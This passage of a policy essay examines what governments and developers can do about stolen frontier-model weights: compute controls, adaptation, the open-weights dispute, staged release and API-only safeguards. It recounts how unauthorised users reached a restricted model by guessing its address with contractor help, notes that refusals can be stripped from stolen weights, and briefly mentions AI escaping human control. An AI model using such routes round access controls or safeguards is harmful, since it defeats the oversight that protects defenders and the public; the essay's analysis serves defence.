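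A state with its own data centres can ignore most controls on computing power. China has its own chip makers and, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, about 15% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Chinese chips are slower and use more power than Nvidia's, so export controls still limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run at once. That limit matters if China wants to serve millions of customers or automate a whole research programme, but much less if it wants to run a hacking operation that needs only a few copies. Foreign inspectors also cannot make a state use chips that report how they are used. Gomes proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but he acknowledges that such agreements are hard to enforce when relations between states are bad.

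Old chips are a problem everywhere. Gomes argues that governments can tolerate them for a while, as they did when phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Each factory that stopped using those chemicals reduced the total harm, but a thief needs only enough old chips to run one model, so replacing most of the world's stock may not hinder him.

The law can reach a criminal group that rents its computers, but the November rule isn't aimed at such groups. Its licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a gang with a front company in Europe falls outside it. Identity checks on every customer would help the police afterwards, but they wouldn't stop the gang unless the provider also checked what the gang was running. Gomes suggests making cloud companies liable for hosting unapproved deployments, which would give them a reason to check.

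Hijackers don't need a front company, because they can load a stolen model onto someone else's servers. Identity checks then fail as they do with stolen API keys, and the location check passes because the chips are where they should be. Sastry and colleagues concede that governing computing power probably can't deal with small-scale uses, and a gang running a stolen copy could well be one.

Compression lets models run on computers that nobody proposes to license. Free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run models with less precisely stored weights on consumer machines. In February 2026 the Chinese Qwen team released models with compressed versions and instructions for running them locally. A trillion-parameter model is too big for a home computer even at half a byte per parameter, so to run it there a thief would have to distil it into a smaller, less capable model. Controls on data-centre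 chips are therefore most useful for the largest models and the heaviest use.

### The power to switch computers off

A system that can shut down a thief's computer can also shut down other people's. Gomes takes this objection seriously and cites Vipra, who argued in 2024 that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down computing they found inconvenient, and that surveillance technologies tend to spread beyond their original purpose. A government could use the controls against researchers, or to help a favoured company against its competitors. Heim, who helped make the 2024 case for governing computing power, has warned that a remote off-switch could deter even friendly countries from buying the chips.

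In reply, Gomes proposes four safeguards. Several parties would have to approve any shutdown or restriction with cryptographic signatures, much as arming a nuclear weapon takes more than one person. A tamper-evident log would record every licence and enforcement action for independent auditors. The rules would expire unless the authorities renewed them. Civil-society groups would have seats in the oversight body, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers. He adds that chips could prove that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model or its data.

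The American measures are far from shared control. One government wrote the November rule, and one company runs the service that collects the location data. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would do the most to prevent abuse, but it could also protect a thief. If rival states must approve, one that has stolen a model can refuse. But rival states that have no say have good reason to build or buy chips without a shutdown switch.

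## The view that society should plan for copies to spread

Even with secure buildings and rules on chips, some thieves would still get working copies of powerful models. Some researchers and companies therefore want the likely victims of AI-assisted attacks, such as hospitals, power companies and software makers, to prepare for attackers who already have the weights. They disagree about whether anyone should try to keep weights secret. Supporters of adaptation accept secrecy as a way to delay the spread of weights, and want society to use that time to strengthen its defences. Supporters of open weights think developers should be free to publish their models, mainly because more people can then use, check and improve them.

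### Secrecy as a way to buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues for treating secrecy as a way to delay misuse. She was replying to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building safeguards into models. Toner shares their fear that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people, but she doubts that restriction can prevent one for more than a couple of years.

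Her reason is that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls fast. Ord's estimate of a fourfold fall each year gives a sense of the speed. A model that costs $100 million to train today would, three years later, cost

$100 million ÷ 4³ ≈ $1.6 million

to match. A rule about the most capable models can concentrate on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A rule meant to stop anyone from getting AI that can help a novice engineer smallpox has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of it.

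Toner calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when that ability is widely available:

length of buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

Society can lengthen the buffer at either end. Toner supports keeping new models private for months or years, which delays wide availability. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and she praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

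Toner's argument is about training getting cheaper, but theft also ends the buffer early. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it to itself, hospitals still have time to prepare for ordinary criminals, but not for the agency. If the thief posts the weights online, the buffer ends for everyone that day. A thief who takes the weights before the developer has tested the model might leave no buffer at all. Adaptation therefore still needs some weight security, and Toner says her view isn't far from that of people who want to stop China from stealing American models and give defenders time.

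In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". By that standard, a policy succeeds if attacks do less damage, even if just as many people have the model. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement restrictions, because restrictions block useful applications as well as harmful ones and become harder to maintain as more companies develop advanced AI.

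Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical of restriction. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI might justify "extraordinary" government action against companies' products. They think such action needs stronger justification the more it rests on anticipated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Enforcing limits on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked partly because the weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

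Supporters of chip controls would object that chips are a bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls a modest and legitimate measure, but they think the best publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. Toner had written that the gap was often a couple of years. A shorter gap leaves less time to build defenses, so more of that work has to start before a dangerous model exists. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise expects the main problem to shift from denying adversaries computing power to hardening the systems they might attack.

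### What preparation involves

Patching is the most familiar part of planning for copies to spread. A stolen model that is good at finding software flaws does less damage if the software's owners have already fixed them. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it many unexpected inputs, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers are free and attackers can use them too, but defenders still gained more, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

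Technology companies can probably manage another such transition better than a school or a small-town water utility. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and rewards for people who report flaws beyond tech companies' products. Toner proposes a campaign to teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face. She also wants new hacking abilities built into defensive software before attackers can get them, which is the purpose of giving defenders early access to a model. Kapoor and Narayanan consider early-access schemes important but insufficient. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software doesn't protect the hospital until someone installs the fix.

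Preparing for biological attacks involves controls on physical steps that a model can't perform alone. Companies that make DNA to order can check requested sequences for dangerous material and find out who wants them. These checks work the same whether the customer got help from a stolen model, a published one or a textbook. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as an example. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 and recommend tighter control of laboratory equipment, precursor materials and sensitive biological databases.

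Screening won't catch someone who can avoid companies that screen, so Toner adds broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better outbreak detection. She says she isn't an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers her lists as sketches. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes using AI for some of the monitoring. Developers would train models on normal activity and known attacks to flag phishing emails, card fraud and malicious DNA designs.

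If attackers have their own copy of a model, incident responders can't search a developer's logs and have only what the victim recorded. Özcan and colleagues want national security, cyber and biosecurity agencies to set up teams to respond to AI-enabled attacks, backed by a national reporting system that can give early warning. The teams would rehearse attacks that combine hacking, disinformation and disruption of infrastructure. The mock attackers would need a model with its refusals removed for the rehearsals to be realistic.

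Some governments already seem to be planning on this basis. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from this warning that the agencies no longer think it is possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious actors. His inference concerns the spread of open models more than theft.

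### The case for publishing weights

Many AI companies defend open weights without mentioning a delay. The dispute escalated in July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter opposing restrictions.

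Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 company signatures that day, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. PPC Land counted 77 organisations by 27 July, which explains why many reports describe a letter from more than 70 companies. Microsoft's website gave a total of more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories include Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models, and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google and OpenAI also signed, although they mostly sell closed models.

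Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to the open-source software that now runs much of the internet. Its signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks": the developer loses control after release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, citing defence, transparency and competition.

They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument. When closed models' guardrails got in the way, the company fell back on an open model, which The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* identifies as GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Theft strengthens the argument, because a thief would have a powerful closed model while most defenders had only its restricted version. But the developer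 could also solve that problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted service, without releasing the weights.

On transparency, the signatories say that closed models can be breached, misused or fail without outsiders noticing. Anyone can test published weights for flaws. Access to the weights is a real advantage for researchers studying a model's internal workings, which they can't do through an API. It helps less with fixing flaws, because a developer can publish a corrected version but someone using the old one for an attack has no reason to switch.

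On competition, the signatories argue that open models lower prices and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also describe a handful of closed models as "single points of failure". If a theft forced a developer to suspend its service, customers with an open alternative could keep working. Apart from that case, the competition argument has little to do with stolen copies.

The signatories ask the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They don't discuss biological weapons or ask for money to patch hospital computers or screen DNA orders, so a government could accept the whole letter without preparing for copies to spread. They also want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Toner's buffer is useful only if governments act on forecasts before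 anyone has been hurt.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July Amodei denied this in a post for Anthropic, calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

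Amodei argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about his two main fears. One is that an authoritarian government could gain military superiority through AI, perhaps with a model it never publishes. The other is that someone could use AI for a cyberattack or a biological attack, which legitimate American businesses are unlikely to do. The same reasoning applies to stolen copies, since a thief won't obey a rule about which models companies may use.

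He rejected two of the signatories' claims, that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the reverse was at least as likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, to show how long defence takes even when it goes well.

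Amodei's alternative to a ban is stricter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would take place before release and cover cyber risks, biological risks and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. He wrote that the tests would have to be global, so China would need to take part. A thief can skip the tests, but defenders could still use the results to learn what a stolen copy could do, which would make it clearer when Toner's buffer starts.

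### Releasing weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, look for a course between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They want the degree of openness to depend on evidence of safety. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would develop the risk thresholds and tests. Their proposals amount to four levels of access:

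- Anyone can download most models.
- Only vetted researchers can download a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value.
- Researchers can experiment with some models in a controlled environment, or sandbox, without getting the weights.
- Nobody outside the developer gets a model that can't be released safely at any level.

For vetted downloads, they point to medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to approved users who meet security standards. But every approved download creates another place from which someone could steal or leak the weights. A sandbox avoids that risk but leaves the developer in sole control of the weights, so it depends on secrecy as much as an API does.

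Tiers also work only if most developers follow them. In 2025 Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, and it released the model only as a service. That July, DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated in May, scored higher than Opus 4 on an index of general ability. The index doesn't measure weapons risk, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, but one company was withholding weights for safety reasons while another published a model of similar general ability. Özcan and colleagues propose that safety institutes in different countries work together on common standards.

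People who hold this view also want developers to build safeguards that are hard to remove from the weights. Some researchers are trying to make models resist tampering, or to erase dangerous knowledge while preserving other abilities. Amodei mentions related work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable parts. If any of these methods worked reliably, its safeguards would hold in stolen copies as well as published ones. Özcan and colleagues describe the methods they reviewed as early-stage and uncertain.

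### When preparation takes too long

The main objection to planning for spread is that some defences take longer to build than attacks take to prepare. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may take months to install the fix, and a new vaccine takes even longer. If AI made it easy to cause a pandemic, a buffer of a few months would be far too short.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attacker still has to get materials, use specialised equipment and master laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can start obstructing those steps now, whichever model the attacker has. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Amodei mainly about whether widely available materials are enough. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports, in which the US National Academies and RAND both concluded that AI could not yet fully automate the creation of a biological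 threat and that the work still took substantial expertise. But RAND also warned that leading models were quickly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both reports predate the models of 2026, so they offer limited reassurance about a copy stolen now.

Nobody can withdraw published weights, either, if the model later proves dangerous. Toner warns that someone might invent a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. An analysis in Lawfare notes that officials who vet a closed model can rely partly on its built-in safeguards, but attackers can remove the safeguards from an open one. The standard for approving open models might therefore be prohibitively high.

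Supporters of open weights can answer that theft is also irreversible and that secrecy may fail without anyone noticing. These are good reasons to prepare for copies to spread, but weaker reasons to publish, because a closed model might stay secret for a year and a thief might not share it, while publication makes it available to everyone at once. The argument for publishing is stronger when a comparable model is already available, since withholding another one then protects very little.

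Society may still have some time to prepare. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* judges that today's Chinese open models aren't capable enough to do much damage, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a British test found Kimi K3's hacking ability well behind the frontier. Semafor's columnist thinks a ban would be unenforceable and wants preparations to start now. Theft of a model's weights could shorten the time available without warning, because the thief would get a frontier model.

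Governments have so far used the time poorly. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. A year later Kapoor and Narayanan called the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. They say this is because many agencies, legislators and local bodies have to cooperate to build resilience, while restricting a few AI companies takes only an executive decision. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that focusing on restricting models may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure.

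Some defenders hope to make up for lost time by using the newest model to protect against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It fails if the attacker has stolen the newest model. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval. She also doesn't expect adaptation to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

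## Staged release after a theft

Of the six governance tools, staged release comes closest to Toner's idea of buying time. Developers use the intervals between stages to learn how people misuse a model and to give defenders, such as software companies and banks, time to fix their systems before attackers have the same ability.

If someone steals the weights during a stage of the release, what the developer learns about its model still applies to the stolen copy. But the developer can't see what the thief does with that copy, because the account checks and logs stay on the developer's own servers. Defenders lose their advantage the day the thief gets the copy running.

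### GPT-2's four sizes

The practice goes back to GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI wrote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of concerns about malicious uses and releasing a much smaller one instead. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI adopted the idea of a "staged release" only in May. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion on 5 November. Synced reported the last release the same day in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

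Bigger versions of GPT-2 wrote more coherently, so OpenAI worried more about their misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used what it learned from each size to decide about releasing the next. In a Cornell University survey, for example, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI cited that small difference as a reason to release the largest one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, found that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for extremist ideologies.

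OpenAI's staff also monitored online forums, where they saw people discussing misuse but no sign that anyone had carried it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Those groups are also among the most likely to steal a model, so seeing no misuse during a release stage is weak evidence that nobody dangerous has it.

Nobody is known to have stolen GPT-2, but other people replicated it before OpenAI finished releasing it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. A student in Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience with language models, published theirs while OpenAI was still withholding the largest size. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the training cost at about $50,000 in cloud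 computing. OpenAI still released the largest size as its last stage, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release to learn from. By then the delay no longer kept the model's capabilities from anyone with a modest budget, though the research done in the meantime was still useful.

A leak of weights has also cut a release stage short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI had meant to publish them anyway, so the leak only made them public sooner. A developer that never intends to publish its weights could lose much more from a leak.

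### Staged release in 2026

OpenAI published the weights of each size of GPT-2 for download. In 2026, developers of the most capable closed models give more users access at each stage of a release but never publish the weights.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had no plans for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The purpose, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders "a head start". The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD,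 an operating system known for its security.

After about six weeks, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Fixing flaws went more slowly. In an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. The patch count was early and probably too low, since some maintainers patch without announcing it. But a patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

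On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June, a Commerce Department directive interrupted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the tier that suits their work.

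President Trump signed an executive order on the same day as the June expansion. It set up a government stage that comes before the partners' stage. Under the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
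3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. A draft in May gave the government 90 days for this stage, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models go through this stage.

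The published order also doesn't specify what "access" means. The preview creates no new copy of the weights if officials send questions to the developer's servers, but if they need the weights for classified tests, the government has to protect a second copy. The order does subject access to cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, so its drafters had at least considered that the reviewers might be a source of leaks.

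In September OpenAI classed its model Astra as Critical in cyber capability and limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It offered the rest of the model more widely, so ordinary customers can use Astra for other work without waiting for the cyber stage to end. A stolen copy would lack any part of the limit that runs on OpenAI's servers, so a thief could use the cyber features while customers were still waiting for them.

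### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Glasswing's restrictions failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, cites an anonymous source who said a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since its launch. The group backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) also mentions.

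The group's method was simple. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named other models, with some help from a person working for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also used data leaked from Mercor, an AI start-up. It reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

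The group used the model by sending requests to machines it didn't control, and none of these accounts suggests that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic or its contractor could therefore end the group's access by closing that route.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. In its statement, the company didn't confirm how the group got in or how long the group had been there. The public learned of the incident two weeks after the launch, through a journalist's source.

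David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak "was bound to happen". He also thought that if a random forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess about who has used the model, and it is weak evidence that anyone has the weights, which Anthropic can guard separately from its partners' accounts. The incident shows that a list of approved users can fail within hours, even when the people who get in have almost no hacking skills.

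### How a theft shortens the head start

A worked example shows what a theft of the weights would do to a programme like Glasswing. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a developer gives its partners a model on day 0 and plans to release it to everyone on day 90. A thief copies the weights on day 10 and needs 20 days to find enough chips and get the copy running. The partners' lead over the thief is

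lead = day the thief's copy starts running − day the defender gets the model

= (10 + 20) − 0 = 30 days.

The partners have lost 60 of their 90 days, and if nobody noticed the theft they will still plan their repairs for day 90.

Thirty days is short compared with the time it takes to fix software. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner, so that users have time to install the patch. At the average patch time of two weeks that Anthropic reported, a flaw found on day 1 would have a patch on about day 15 and become public on about day 60. The thief's copy would be running on day 30, about 15 days into the 45 that users have to install the patch. It could find the same flaw and use it against anyone who had not yet installed the patch.

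The thief may copy the weights before day 0, since they exist as soon as training ends and the government preview can add 30 days before the partners get the model. If the thief copied them on the first day of that preview and needed 20 days to get them running, the stolen copy would be running ten days before any partner had access. With a 14-day preview, the partners would start six days ahead of the thief. A longer preview gives officials more time to test the model, but a theft during the preview does the most damage to the defenders' lead.

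Detecting a theft helps even if it can't undo it. A developer that discovers the theft on day 12 has 18 days to warn its partners and bring in more defenders before the thief can start. This is another good reason to track who copies the weights, beyond those that supporters of security first already give. Companies also need a plan for telling people about a theft, because a developer that fears embarrassment or a fall in its share price may spend those 18 days deciding what to announce.

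Even without a theft, a stage would eventually end. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. A three-month head start fits within that time. A much longer one might continue past a rival's release, after which it would protect nobody.

### The defenders who are still waiting

The 30-day figure applies only to organisations on the original list. Anthropic added its second group of partners 56 days after the launch. If we keep the example's invented theft and add a second group on day 56, the leads are as follows.

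| Who gets the model | Day they get it | Lead over a thief who starts on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners | 0 | 30 days ahead |
| Second group | 56 | 26 days behind |
| Everyone else | 90 | 60 days behind |

A secret theft during a staged release puts those still waiting for access at a disadvantage. Before the theft, neither a hospital waiting for the model nor the criminals who might attack it had access. Afterwards the criminals have the model, while the developer's policy still keeps it from the hospital. Lindner expected smaller companies to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks even without a theft.

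These organisations still get some protection while they wait, because most of them run software that somebody else maintains, and a launch partner's fixes reach its customers too. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and everyone who updated the browser benefited. Anthropic chose its June partners partly on these grounds, estimating that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If a developer can only admit a few hundred organisations, it makes sense to start with the ones whose code is most widely used.

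That choice does much less for a local utility that relies on old or custom software, or has nobody free to install updates. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, at most one in a thousand of that total. The executive order also told the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. That could get some of them access sooner, though the order sets no number or date.

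### Shorter stages, no stages or wider early access

In the worked example, the last 60 days of the stage delay defenders' access without restricting the thief. Ending the stage on day 30 would give everyone still waiting the model 60 days sooner. This argument for shorter stages gets stronger as theft becomes easier, because a developer can expect to lose the weights earlier.

But the thief is rarely the only attacker. If an intelligence agency keeps its stolen copy to itself, a shorter stage also gives criminals the model 60 days earlier. Filters on the public service might stop them from using it for attacks, but Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos. Until one does, a routine 30-day stage would help defenders against thieves but would also help criminals. A developer could instead keep the longer stage and commit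 in advance to shortening it if it discovers a theft. That commitment wouldn't help if nobody noticed the theft, which RAND's research suggests may be usual when a state is the thief.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued for releasing GPT-2 without stages. They said OpenAI's delay worked only if the model was hard to replicate, and two students had shown that it wasn't. Because language models were also the best tool for detecting machine-written text, they thought publishing would help defenders more than waiting. Some researchers at the time dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt, while others thought it was a sensible precaution.

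Their reasoning holds when almost any attacker could get the model, as would happen if a thief posted a frontier model's weights online. Criminals would download them, while a bank or a hospital would probably hesitate to run a stolen file, so continuing the staged release would mainly restrain people who obey the law. The argument is much weaker for a copy that one agency keeps secret. Two students could replicate GPT-2 for about $50,000, whereas Anthropic expected in June that other AI companies would take another 6 to 12 months to match Mythos Preview. Dropping the stages after such a theft would give the model's hacking ability to everyone else.

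A developer could also decide never to release a model, which some people might prefer if the model is good at hacking. That prevents customers from misusing it. But if someone steals the weights, the thief has the model and outside defenders never get it.

Wider early access works better than shorter stages or none, because it doesn't require the developer to know whether a theft has happened. In the example, every organisation that joins on day 0 gets the full 30-day lead if there was a theft and all 90 days if there wasn't. Adding users needn't make the weights easier to steal, because a developer can open more accounts on existing services without sending the weights anywhere new. Glasswing's participants, for example, could reach the model through Anthropic's own service or the platforms of three cloud companies.

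More accounts mean more unauthorised use, as Lindner warned. That is easier to accept than a theft of the weights, because a developer can close an account it no longer trusts. It also helps if the developer finds the intruders before journalists do. Anthropic requires new Glasswing partners to meet its security requirements, which limits the risk but favours organisations that already have security staff.

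Someone also has to choose who gets early access, and the executive order gives the government a part in that choice. Within weeks, one developer followed a similar process, releasing a new model on 26 June first to a small group of partners at the government's request, after telling officials who they were, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. A company denied early access in this way would get the model later than its competitors and any thief. Published criteria for admission would make it harder to exclude companies for political reasons.

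Too few people are also available to fix the flaws that wider access would uncover. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance briefing to which more than 250 security leaders contributed. They saw the main difficulty as deciding which flaws pose a real risk and fixing those before anyone exploits them. Giving Mythos Preview to a thousand more organisations would produce more reports for maintainers who were already asking Anthropic to slow down. Some partners now use the model to write patches, and Anthropic plans to shift its support towards fixing flaws and installing patches. When it launched Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

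## API-only access and usage policies after a theft

API-only access lets a developer close accounts, which makes wider early access less risky. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can also refuse, record or alter any exchange.

### What a developer can control from its servers

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a developer hosting a model can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They conclude that a developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. A developer also loses them over a stolen copy, but keeps them over its own service.

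| Control | On the developer's service | With a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer can turn away anonymous customers or barred countries | Whoever has the file decides who uses it |
| Usage limits | Each account gets a maximum number of requests | Only the holder's supply of chips limits use |
| Filters | Separate software blocks or redirects risky requests | None, unless the holder adds some |
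| Monitoring | The developer logs requests and looks for patterns | Any logs are on the holder's machines |
| Bans | The developer closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Updates | One change reaches every customer | The copy stays as it was on the day of the theft |
| Withdrawal | The developer takes the model offline | The copy keeps running |

The sixth row partly favours the developer. The developer's customers get each improved version, while the thief has to do any further training himself. The stolen file includes the refusals the developer trained into the model, but someone who holds the weights can remove them.

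### One set of weights sold as two products

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 shows how much can depend on software outside the weights. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, starting with the Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as "the same underlying model as Fable 5" with some safeguards lifted, and attributes the different names to the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported that they share one model.

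Fable 5's main safeguard works as follows:

1. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check for signs of misuse.
2. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, they stop Fable 5 from answering it.
3. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch.

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. In the rest, the company considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, cites an engineering post in which Anthropic describes the protective layer as a configuration that it applies when the model runs, separate from the weights.

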